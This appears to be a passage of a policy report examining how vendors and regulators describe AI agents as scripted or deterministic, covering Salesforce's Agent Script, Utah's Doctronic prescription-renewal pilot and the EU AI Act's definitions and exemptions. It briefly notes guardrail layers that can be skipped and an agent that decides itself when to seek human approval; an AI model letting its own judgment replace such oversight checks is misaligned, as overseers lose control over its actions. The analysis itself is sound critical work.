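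Some code may not run. The guide recommends putting business rules in a block that runs after the model has finished, which it calls "the guardrail layer". But if the developer has marked an action's output for direct display to the customer, the platform can exit early and skip that block. Salesforce documents this behaviour and recommends moving essential rules elsewhere. Salesforce's pages also differ on when the block runs. The guide and Shrivastava place it after the model's response, while *Agent Script Flow of Control* places it before the software sends the prompt. A deployer who relies on the block to catch something the model has done should test it first.

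### "Never mention another company's product"

Salesforce uses the word "deterministic" less carefully when it writes for a general business audience. *The "Intern" in the Machine*, its essay on why LLMs need scripts, describes a service agent the company built for its own customers, which began recommending competitors' software. Staff responded with "a rigid, deterministic rule": "Never mention another company's product." This made the agent useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. Staff then replaced the rule with an instruction to act in the customer's best interest "while maintaining your identity as a Salesforce employee".

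The essay doesn't show that code enforced the first rule. It quotes the rule as an English sentence addressed to the agent, which is how a rule in a prompt would look. To enforce it in code, Salesforce would have needed something like a filter that searched each reply for the names of other companies' products, and the essay mentions neither a filter nor a list of names. There may still have been code that the essay omits, since it describes the later change as a move away from "if-then" rules. The agent's uselessness fits either explanation, because a model that generally obeys its prompt would also have refused to discuss other products.

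The essay seems to call the rule deterministic because its wording allows no exceptions. But by the standard of Salesforce's own guide, a strictly worded sentence in a prompt is still a suggestion. A bank that read the essay could put "never quote an interest rate" in a prompt and sincerely tell customers that a deterministic rule prevents the agent from quoting one.

Elsewhere the essay argues that the biggest mistake businesses make is to think of agents as traditional software. They test an agent on prepared data for months until it seems flawless, then launch it and consider the job done. Because agents are probabilistic and users are unpredictable, Salesforce sensibly recommends monitoring and adjusting agents continually. But its marketing encourages the same mistake. Salesforce's *How Agentforce Works* invites customers to use its testing tools to ensure that agents "perform flawlessly"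 and then to "deploy with confidence".

The essay also compares an agent to an intern, who starts with a script and earns more freedom over time. It predicts that scripts will become more flexible as companies learn how their agents perform. A deployer that follows this plan will have to keep revising what it tells the public, because the old description can become false each time it loosens the script, as happened to NEDA after a single upgrade.

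### Progress or retreat

After The Information's report, some commentators concluded that Salesforce was giving up on LLMs. The most quoted line came from Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes her as saying "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago", while Morgan quotes the line as "more trust in the LLM a year ago". She attributed the decline to the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore specific instructions.

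A Salesforce spokesperson denied that the company was backtracking and said it was being more intentional about its use of LLMs. Thattai told Morgan that LLMs were "a remarkable technology", but that "the LLM alone is not sufficient" and that Salesforce had said so from the start. Agents also need a company's data, a reliable way to execute processes, and tools for oversight. Thattai argued that "90% consistency is not okay" in financial services or healthcare.

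Keenan, an independent analyst, went further in the company's defence. *What the “Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs” crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy* argues that critics were judging business systems by their experience of chatting with ChatGPT. Keenan says that the model has always been one component among several in a business system, and that fixed rules, approvals and logs make it safe to use. But Keenan concedes that customers were right to question reliability if vendors had sold them autonomy without guardrails.

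The new design looks like an engineering improvement. It can guarantee that an identity check comes before an order lookup, while still letting customers ask for the order in their own words. Returning to fully scripted chatbots would have removed that flexibility, and Mui argues that large decision trees become hard to maintain whenever a company changes its products. Mui also points to similar moves by OpenAI, the voice AI company ElevenLabs and the customer service company Intercom.

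Thattai's "from the start" is only partly right. The 2024 announcements did mention company data, existing workflows and guardrails, but they also presented the absence of preprogrammed scenarios as an advantage over older chatbots. Salesforce now sells a language for programming such scenarios. A customer who bought Agentforce in 2024 because it needed no script could reasonably feel that the advice had changed.

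### What the product pages promise now

Salesforce's current product page, *Agent Script*, promises to "eliminate the inherent randomness of Large Language Models" so that critical workflows follow "the exact same steps every single time". Agent Script can deliver that consistency for steps that run as code. The claim about eliminating randomness is false if taken literally, because a script does not change the model, whose output can still vary wherever the agent calls it. Salesforce's developer documentation makes more modest claims. *Get Started with Agent Script* describes workflows that "don't rely solely on interpretation by an LLM", and another Salesforce article calls AI agents "inherently nondeterministic".

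A deployer who says that its agent uses Agent Script reveals little about the agent's limits. According to the product page, anyone using the new builder is "always writing Agent Script", even when they work in a visual editor or describe the agent in ordinary English. The resulting script could be mostly prompt text. A developer who types "If the order total is over $100, then offer free shipping", one of Salesforce's examples, would need to check whether the builder had turned it into logic or prompt text. Kharrat, a product director at Salesforce, distinguishes six levels of control on the platform, from an agent that chooses its actions without instructions to one that Agent Script controls deterministically, and an agent described only as running on Agentforce could be at any of them.

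A Salesforce product page still describes agents as "autonomous, proactive applications". *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats* (Rijo, 2026) describes seven ready-made agents that the company released in September 2026. Salesforce promotes one of them, Marshall, for its "deterministic execution" of back-office processes and its record of every action, and another, Hunter, for its ability to pursue a sales goal for weeks. Hunter was still in a pilot, with general release planned for November.

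In Salesforce's example, a seller asks Hunter to rescue at-risk deals. Hunter makes a plan and decides when it can act alone and when it should ask the seller for approval. Rijo points out that Salesforce does not explain in the announcement how to configure these guardrails or set the approval thresholds. If the model decides when to ask, the guardrail depends on the judgment of the system it is supposed to limit.

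Other vendors emphasise different things. Fin, formerly Intercom, competed with Salesforce until June 2026, when Salesforce agreed to buy it for about $3.6 billion. Salesforce's announcement (2026) describes Fin's agent mainly by its results: it resolves complex queries "end-to-end", with "industry-leading resolution rates". A high resolution rate does not show that an agent follows the policies of the company that deploys it. If Cursor's customer had accepted the invented device limit, a support dashboard might well have counted the conversation as resolved.

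Neuron7, a smaller company that sells AI for technical service, welcomed Salesforce's October 2025 announcements as proof that "Rules-based AI is critical" and wrote that two people who ask the same question should get the same answer. By "rules-based" it meant hybrid features that add if-then logic to an AI agent, and it was promoting its own "agentic AI" at the time. A deployer who repeats the phrase "rules-based AI" to customers or officials may unknowingly imply that the agent cannot compose its own replies.

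## Doctronic in Utah: a prescription agent described in a regulatory agreement

Officials can also repeat a company's description of its agent. In January 2026 Utah announced that it would be the first US state to let an AI system take part in renewing prescriptions. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public page from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, describes the work as "routine, guideline-based prescription renewals" and says the system will operate "within strict parameters". Most of the first phrase comes from a proposal by Doctronic, the company that runs the system. The state published the proposal as part of its contract with Doctronic, so anyone can compare the state's description with the company's account of what the system does.

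### What Utah agreed to

Doctronic runs a website where people discuss their health with an AI system and can pay for a video visit with a doctor. It also wanted the AI to renew prescriptions, which state law does not allow. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the AI office), which the legislature created in 2024, can relax a rule for one company for a limited time if the agency in charge of the rule agrees. Here that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses doctors. Federal law does not technically allow AI prescribing either, but the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

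The contract is the AI office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. Schedule A sets out which rules the Division will not enforce for 12 months. Schedule B is Doctronic's proposal, which the company must follow, and Schedule C lists the drugs. Under Schedule B, a renewal works like this:

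1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system reads the drug and dose from the photo and compares them with the patient's record in Surescripts, a national network for prescription data.
3. It questions the patient about the drug and their health.
4. It decides whether a renewal is appropriate. If so, it sends the pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If not, it passes the case to a physician.

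In the first phase, a physician also checks each renewal before the pharmacy receives it.

Every prescription carries a physician's name. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI office writes that this puts "an accountable practitioner behind every order" and that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". Those claims are hard to reconcile with Schedule A, in which the Division promised not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a physician whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. The waiver probably matters little while physicians review every case, because a reviewer does more than that. It would matter more once the system sends renewals by itself. Patients keep their right to sue in either case.

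### Administrative work or clinical judgment

Doctronic wrote in Schedule B that its AI would take over "repetitive administrative tasks". A few pages later, it described an eight-part medical assessment that "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow". The system has to:

- confirm the drug, the dose and how the patient takes it
- establish which condition the drug treats
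- judge whether it is still working
- screen for side effects
- check for interactions with the patient's other drugs and supplements
- ask about recent illnesses, changes in chronic conditions and laboratory tests
- confirm allergies
- review symptoms related to the drug or the condition

The first description is partly true. As Doctronic points out, doctors often renew a long-standing prescription without speaking to the patient, or after asking a standard set of questions. But this only shows that the work is often routine for a doctor. A patient on a blood pressure drug might tell the system, "I'm a bit wobbly in the mornings." Someone or something then has to decide whether that is a side effect, which can't be looked up in a list.

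Doctronic proposed a "multi-agent AI system" rather than a scripted questionnaire, which could ask every patient the same questions and apply fixed rules to the answers. The contract requires the company to tell users that they are dealing with generative AI before the system discusses their request. A patient therefore learns more about the system than someone who reads only the state's summary, which calls renewals "the kind of administrative work that often slows down clinics".

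Wording could affect how strictly a state supervises such a system. Doctronic argued in its proposal that routine refills are lower-risk encounters and could therefore be "subject to lower regulatory scrutiny". The AI office reused much of the proposal's wording on its public page and strengthened Doctronic's promise to work within "clearly defined parameters" to "strict parameters".

In their publicity, both parties stressed autonomy instead. Their joint news release, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), called the system "autonomous AI" that would "legally participate in medical decision-making". As of June 2026, Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* advertised the authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop", although a physician was still approving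 every renewal. The claim may be defensible as a description of what the contract eventually permits, but a patient would probably think it described the current service, as some of the press did. The July headline of Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026) stated that Utah had let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor.

### Which constraints could code enforce?

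The agreement sets many limits on the system but rarely specifies whether each one is a line in a prompt or a check in code.

| Claimed constraint | What the contract shows about enforcement | Could ordinary code enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Only drugs on a fixed list (the formulary) | Doctronic promises not to renew others | Yes, by looking up the drug |
| No controlled substances | Doctronic promises to leave them off the list | Yes, with the same lookup |
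| No new prescriptions or changes to treatment | The system compares the label with Surescripts, and a newer prescription with a different dose goes to a physician | Mostly, by comparing drug, dose and schedule |
| A limited number of renewals before the patient must see a clinician | Identity checks prevent duplicate accounts, but the contract gives no number | Yes, with a counter |
| A human review whenever the patient asks | The patient's screen offers the option throughout | Yes, with a button |
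| Automatic escalation of complex or risky cases | The contract mentions "predetermined safety thresholds" but gives none | Only in part, because the model often has to recognise the problem |
| Full logging | Doctronic promises to log "every decision point" | Yes, for messages and actions |

The AI office later reported that "hard stops" prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances, which suggests a check in code. Such a check depends on which drugs are listed. Doctronic had described its formulary as focused on drugs with low abuse potential, but one of the original 192 entries was a headache drug containing butalbital, a barbiturate, and a check that applied the list perfectly would have allowed it. The AI office has since removed butalbital, along with flecainide, a drug for heart rhythm problems.

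The formulary also gives generic names, mostly without a dose or form. Doctronic's public version excludes injectables "by design", yet it lists Depo-Provera, an injected contraceptive, as a brand of medroxyprogesterone. A lookup by generic name alone could not distinguish the injection from the tablet, though Doctronic may have a separate check for this.

The rule against new prescriptions has a similar gap. Code can confirm that a renewal matches the last prescription on record. But the AI office later acknowledged that pharmacy data may still show a prescription as active after a doctor has stopped the drug. The system could then restart a treatment that a doctor had ended while still following the rule.

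According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, the system uses First Data Bank, a commercial drug database, to screen for drug interactions. Finding a known conflict between two drugs in the patient's record therefore need not depend on a language model. But many supplements and non-prescription drugs are not in the record, so the system has to ask about them. If the patient answers "something for my joints", the model must work out what that is or ask again.

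Automatic escalation is the constraint that matters most for safety and depends most on the model's judgment. Software can escalate a dose mismatch without the model, but it can escalate a case for "clinical complexity" only after something has recognised the case as complex. Schedule B provides for a second LLM to review all conversations, which could catch some of what the first one misses. However, neither model can react to a symptom that nobody asked about and the patient did not mention.

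Logging lets someone find a bad renewal later but does not prevent it. The AI office also reported that an outside security test found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use, though the office judged that the guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely.

### Three phases and no pass mark

Schedule B gradually reduces the amount of human review:

- **Phase 1.** For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal decision before the pharmacy receives the prescription.
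- **Phase 2.** For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
- **Phase 3.** Physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system.

Press accounts differed on what the 250 referred to. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, while Drug Topics (2026) described the first 250 requests overall. The signed agreement specifies 250 patients in total. According to the AI office's FAQ, the parties later switched to a per-class count, and each "medication group" now needs 250 filled prescriptions before it can advance. The AI office must also approve each advance.

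This rule is much stricter. Schedule C sorts the drugs into nine classes, so if those are the groups, physicians would have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole formulary reached Phase 2. Drugs within a group can still differ, however. Aspirin is in the same class as apixaban and rivaroxaban, two blood thinners that can cause serious bleeding, so that class could in theory advance mainly because of aspirin renewals.

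The contract does not state a pass mark for any phase. Schedule B's list of benchmarks names things to measure, such as the share of requests that the AI approves and how often physicians agree with it, but not the values Doctronic has to reach. According to the AI office's FAQ, companies do not set their own benchmarks, and "missing a benchmark" stops a pilot from advancing. Without published values, only the AI office and Doctronic can know whether the company has missed a benchmark.

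The state did set accuracy thresholds for a similar pilot, in which Legion Health uses AI to renew psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the AI to reach a physician agreement rate above 98% over the first 250 requests and above 99% over the next 1,000. Even a perfect record over 250 cases would not rule out a rare but serious error, but a published threshold at least lets outsiders see whether a company has met it.

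Schedule B requires the reviewing physicians to be licensed, but not to be independent of Doctronic. Elsewhere the contract refers to the company's "in-house licensed physicians", and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* confirms that Doctronic's own physicians supplied the first results. These physicians have some reason to be careful, because patients can sue over a harmful renewal, but their employer benefits if they agree with the AI often enough for the pilot to advance. The AI office has since begun an independent review.

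Phase 2 may also involve less review than the contract requires. Fierce Healthcare reported in August that Doctronic would check a 10% sample of cases in that phase, but Schedule B requires a review of every decision for 1,000 patients. The publication may have confused Phase 2 with Phase 3, or the parties may have agreed to a change. This is worth settling before Phase 2 begins, because a 10% sample would leave about 900 of every 1,000 decisions unchecked.

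### The 99.2% figure

Doctronic supported its proposal with a study in which its AI's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of cases. Utah officials said the study informed their decision to go ahead, according to Medical Economics.

The study, *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, compared the AI with board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care video or telephone visits. Its authors include Doctronic's two founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. Experts reviewed the cases where the two differed and preferred the AI's performance in 36.1% of them. The study reported no clinical hallucinations.

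The study provides relevant evidence about whether the system can interview a patient and reach a sensible conclusion, but little evidence about refills. An urgent-care patient needs a plan for a new complaint, whereas a refill requires checking whether anything has changed since a doctor made the patient's existing plan. The dangerous error in a refill is to continue a drug that the patient should stop or have checked, and the study was not designed to measure how often the AI does that.

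The two percentages also suggest that treatment plans can match quite easily, since in at least 18% of the visits the plans matched although the leading diagnoses did not. This is plausible in urgent care, where different minor infections may all call for rest and fluids. The 99.2% figure therefore does not measure how often the AI understood what was wrong with the patient.

Doctronic nevertheless cites the figure on its page about the refill programme.

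### The medical board asks for a suspension

On April 20, 2026, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board advises the Division on licensing doctors. The members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and that people with medical backgrounds should review such proposals first.

They also argued that each refill requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making" and is therefore not an administrative task, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and make sure the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without reassessment could remain on outdated treatment for months or years. The members supported experiments with AI in principle and offered to help design safer ones.

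The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the two agencies replied that several medical professionals had vetted the proposal and that it included many of their suggested changes. They listed the limits on the system and the requirement that it escalate difficult cases. They denied any financial interest in the outcome and objected that the members had acted outside a public meeting. They mainly argued that a physician was still reviewing every decision, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They invited the board to examine the data and to help vet future proposals.

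That argument is a good answer to the demand for an immediate suspension, as long as the reviews are careful, but not to the objection to Phases 2 and 3, in which patients would receive their drugs before any physician had looked at the case. The agencies also defended the pilot by stressing that the AI performs a "comprehensive medical assessment that mirrors human clinical decision-making". This largely concedes the board's point about what a refill involves, so the remaining disagreement is over whether the AI can perform that assessment.

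The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, took a position between the two in a June letter to the board. It urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence of safety, but did not ask for the current phase to stop. It argued that agreement rates alone cannot provide this evidence, and that an evaluation should also look for clinically important problems the system misses. It warned that automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily, could make reviewers agree with the AI more often than if they had judged the case first.

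In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards. But TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Mello finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Tessa's upgrade is an example. Mello now sits on the AI office's healthcare advisory group, and the office and the board have since formed a joint working group.

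### What the AI office conceded in May

On May 6 the AI office examined one of the critics' main concerns in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), whether Doctronic should need a patient's full medical record before renewing a drug. Surescripts mostly shows which prescriptions a patient has filled. A medical record can also show that the patient's kidneys are failing, that she is pregnant, or that a hospital stopped the drug last month.

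The office argued that a strict requirement would hold the AI to a higher standard than several existing services. Doctors covering for a colleague often approve refills from a queue with little individual review. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill, generally for 30 days, without asking the prescriber. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. The office also said a strict rule could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Going without medication is also dangerous, and the office cited an estimate of 125,000 deaths a year in the United States from patients not taking their drugs as prescribed.

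The office was open about the limits of these comparisons. An emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them, but the AI has neither advantage. The office also acknowledged that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

It recommended a compromise in which Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and would record the reason if they declined both. This rested partly on the claim that the formulary already excluded the drugs for which a full record matters most. The memorandum's own examples of useful information in a record give reason to doubt that claim. They include kidney tests for metformin, liver tests for statins and thyroid tests, yet metformin, several statins and the thyroid drug levothyroxine are all on the formulary.

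Doctronic does not alert a patient's own doctor to a renewal, so a full record is also the patient's best protection against one that contradicts that doctor's plans. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that patients are responsible for telling their doctors about renewals, and that the company reports its refills to Surescripts, where connected record systems can retrieve them.

Doctronic's terms of service had stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Since renewals in Utah are free, the cap would often have been $200. The AI office wanted the malpractice disclaimer removed and the cap lifted for renewals. It reasoned that Doctronic, through its AI, was in practice "exercising the clinical judgment" that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims. The office had described the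 same work to the public as administrative, but the memorandum's description of it as clinical judgment fits the eight-part assessment much better.

The office also proposed stricter, more enforceable rules for some riskier drugs. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the system would have to ask the patient about specific signs of bleeding, certain other drugs and any recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last 30 days, the patient would have to see a physician at around day 90, and the system could not release the drug without current laboratory results on file.

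Code can enforce nearly all of this if patients answer by pressing "yes" or "no". If they answer in their own words, a model has to decide whether "my gums are a bit pink when I brush" counts as bleeding. The proposal also leaves out ticagrelor, a drug on the formulary that works much like clopidogrel and likewise raises the risk of bleeding.

### The first five months

In May the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended a renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one physician considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended one.

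For every 1,000 requests, these rates work out roughly as follows:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal and the first physician agrees | 655 |
| First physician wants more information, but the second agrees with the AI | 43 |
| Neither physician is satisfied | 22 |
| AI escalates and the physician agrees | 193 |
| AI escalates and the physician finds it overly cautious | 87 |

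*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, sums this up as reviewers agreeing with the AI "as often as they agree with each other". The published percentages cannot establish that, because a second physician gave an opinion only when the first had disagreed with the AI. A second opinion could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If two physicians had reviewed every recommendation, both would have accepted at most 91% of them.

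Neither figure would meet the standard of more than 98% for Legion. The comparison is imperfect because Legion handles a narrower range of drugs and the state may count agreement differently for it. Still, it suggests that the lack of a pass mark in Doctronic's contract matters.

The physicians also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer might see nothing wrong in the file and approve the renewal. Schedule B does require reviewers to assess the accuracy of the patient's history, but to do that they would need to call some patients or check their medical records.

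Some optimism is also reasonable. By April, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic's analysis rated the disagreements between the AI and physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. The AI often erred on the side of caution, and the AI office wrote that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) called the results "very reasonable" and quoted the founders' argument that cheap AI consultations could turn a shortage of care into an engineering problem. A patient who would otherwise run out of blood pressure pills may well be better off with a slightly imperfect renewal than with none.

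But the 22 unresolved cases per 1,000 matter more as the phases advance. In Phase 1, a physician can hold back such a prescription. In Phase 3, if the rate stayed the same, a monthly sample of 5 to 10% would catch only one or two of the 22, and only after the patients had their drugs. The system may also become less cautious. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, which would reduce unnecessary escalations but could also approve some renewals that should have been escalated. As with Tessa, the earlier results might then no longer apply.

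The pilot was still in Phase 1 in August 2026. Its first term ended in October, and the AI office says the pilot will continue only if the office decides to renew it.

### From refills to first prescriptions

Utah has expanded the programme. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. In its slides, the AI office asked the medical board for help with about 40 new proposals. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the state has also approved August AI, which also handles refills, and an online programme from Expect Fitness that designs pelvic floor exercises. Neither had started by early October.

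The largest step is a pilot by Nolla Health, which launched in September. Its app diagnoses acne in adults and prescribes creams and gels without requiring a doctor to choose the treatment first. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews the prescriptions daily. After that, a sample is reviewed weekly. The AI office's FAQ describes a stricter first stage, in which two independent physicians review each prescription, and says the pilot can advance only with at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops".

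Nolla makes a more specific claim about its constraints than Doctronic did. It says its system cannot "improvise treatments" and can only select from approved treatment pathways, using photos of the face and structured clinical data. If code enforces that selection, the app could not prescribe an unapproved drug, just as Erica could not send a reply that wasn't written in advance. It could still select the wrong treatment or treat a condition that is not acne.

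The AI office now expects future proposals for new prescriptions to have "deterministic, rules-based guardrails", and cites Nolla's exclusions as an example to follow. One exclusion blocks or escalates patients whose acne scores above 3.5 on a standard severity scale. Code can apply that limit reliably, but if a model estimates the score from a photo and gives a patient with severe acne a 3.4, the patient will pass the check.

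## Laws that treat rule-based systems more lightly

Utah set Doctronic's duties in a contract with that one company. Most lawmakers write general rules, and many of these regulate simple software less strictly than AI, or not at all. A company that calls its chatbot "rule-based" may therefore be making a claim about which laws apply to it. In the European Union, the software's design matters more than this label, but a new Colorado law refers directly to how companies advertise a chatbot and what they write in its terms of use.

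### What counts as AI in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies only to AI systems. It defines these as systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input "how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Under Recital 12 in the Act's preamble, the definition should not cover systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU's July 2026 amendments left the definition unchanged.

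The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude from the definition any software that follows fixed human-written rules without "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage of its life. One example is a database query for everyone who bought a certain product last month. A chatbot that offers menus and follows branches written by staff also fits this exclusion well.

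Many scripted chatbots do not qualify for the EU AI Act's exclusion of rule-based systems, because one of their parts has learned from data. The European Commission gives a spam filter trained on emails that people have labelled as an example of an AI system. An intent classifier works in much the same way, with labels such as "return an item". Erica, which uses machine learning to choose among stored answers, would therefore very probably be an AI system if Bank of America offered it in the EU, and so would Tessa as its designers first built it. Bank of America's statement that Erica is not generative would still be true, but it would not exempt Erica from the Act.

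Software can also count as AI without any machine learning. The European Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI. In these, programmers encoded doctors' knowledge, and an inference engine drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms. Yet the Commission excludes a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions with a formula. The distinction is hard to pin down, because both systems apply human-written rules to situations their programmers never saw. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a commentary on the legal blog Data Protection Report, says the Commission's reasoning is unclear but seems to exclude systems with basic rules and include those with complex ones.

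In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) raised a more specific objection about logistic regression, a simple statistical method for estimating how likely something is to belong to a category. The Commission lists the method among optimisation techniques that fall outside the definition, and suggests that many years of established use can be a sign that a system does only basic data processing. ICCL called this reasoning "bizarre" and argued that logistic regression remains within the Act when it helps decide, for example, who receives public benefits. The passages ICCL criticised in February 2025 are still in the version dated July 2025.

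This dispute matters for chatbots because developers can build an intent classifier with logistic regression, so a vendor could argue that its scripted chatbot is not an AI system. The argument looks weak, since the classifier determines how the chatbot answers a person and does not merely speed up a calculation, but the guidelines are loose enough that a vendor could try it.

The word "solely" in recital 12 may also cause trouble. Suppose a developer describes a refund policy in English and an LLM turns it into a decision tree that runs as ordinary code. The chatbot cannot compose its own replies, but people did not define all its rules. The guidelines do not discuss this case. The safest reading is that a person should at least have checked and adopted every branch.

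The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. But under the guidelines, whether a system meets the definition depends on its "specific architecture and functionality", so a deployer cannot take a system outside the Act by calling it scripted.

### The exemption for narrow procedural tasks

The European Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the EU AI Act. The heaviest duties, such as risk management and human oversight, apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists many of these, covering particular uses in eight areas, including education, employment, credit and public benefits. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027.

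Even a system on that list can escape the high-risk category. Under Article 6(3), its provider can exempt it if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. (The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and launches it under its own name. This is often the vendor but can be the deployer.) The system must also meet one of four conditions:

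- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It prepares for an assessment that comes later.

A system that profiles people, meaning that it evaluates personal aspects such as their health, reliability or finances, can never use the exemption.

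The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret "narrow procedural task" strictly, although the phrase sounds like one a vendor could stretch. A system for visa applications may qualify if it converts scanned documents into text, files them in fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" and marks exact duplicates. It could also return incomplete forms to applicants. It would no longer qualify if it labelled documents as "useful" or "less useful", hid some of them or suggested what the official should do next.

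The condition concerns the task a system performs, so being scripted does not help a system qualify. An LLM that only sorts documents into folders could qualify, but a chatbot with stored replies could not if its classifier decided who was entitled to a benefit.

The draft also closes two loopholes. A vendor might split an agent into a document reader, an eligibility checker and a letter writer, and claim that each performs a small procedural task. The Commission would assess them as one system if their joint output materially influences the decision, and it explicitly applies this to AI agents that work through linked actions. A provider also cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", because human review counts only as evidence that the system's own task is limited.

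A provider that uses the exemption has to leave a record. Before launch, it must write an assessment that sets out:

1. what the system is for
2. why it falls under Annex III
3. which of the four conditions it meets, and why
4. why it does not profile people

Authorities can demand this document at any time. The provider must also register the system in an EU database.

The Commission proposed deleting the registration duty, but Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, restored it with simpler content, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The preamble to the final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Registration also lets deployers check a vendor's claim, which the Commission encourages them to do before buying.

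Some of the detail may still change. The Commission published the draft guidelines on May 19, 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (*Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, 2026), the consultation ran until July 23 and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Like the guidelines on the definition, the final version will not be binding.

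### One refund agent under two descriptions

The shop that refuses refunds after 30 days uses a refund agent that its vendor could describe as scripted or as generative. "Scripted" could mean a program with only menus and human-written rules, or a quite different one that uses a trained classifier to choose among stored replies.

| Under the AI Act | Scripted: menus and rules only | Scripted: trained classifier | Generative |
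|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Probably not | Very probably | Yes |
| Must the shop support its staff's understanding of AI? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must customers learn that they are dealing with AI? | No | Yes, unless it is obvious | Yes, unless it is obvious |
| Must the text carry a machine-readable mark showing that AI generated it? | No | No, because people wrote the replies | Yes |
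| Do the high-risk duties apply? | No | No | No |

The two scripted versions differ from each other more than the second one differs from the generative agent. Replacing stored replies with an LLM adds one duty, the machine-readable mark. That duty and the duty to tell customers about the AI both fall on the provider, and the shop would be the provider only if it had commissioned the agent and launched it under its own name. Neither duty makes the agent's answers about refunds more accurate.

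The last row is the same throughout because Annex III does not cover refunds for ordinary purchases. No matter how freely the agent writes, the shop does not need the exemption in Article 6(3), and nobody has to document or register anything under it.

Describing an agent as scripted is also unlikely to affect liability for a false answer, because neither the court in Hamm nor the tribunal in *Moffatt* needed to know what kind of chatbot was involved.

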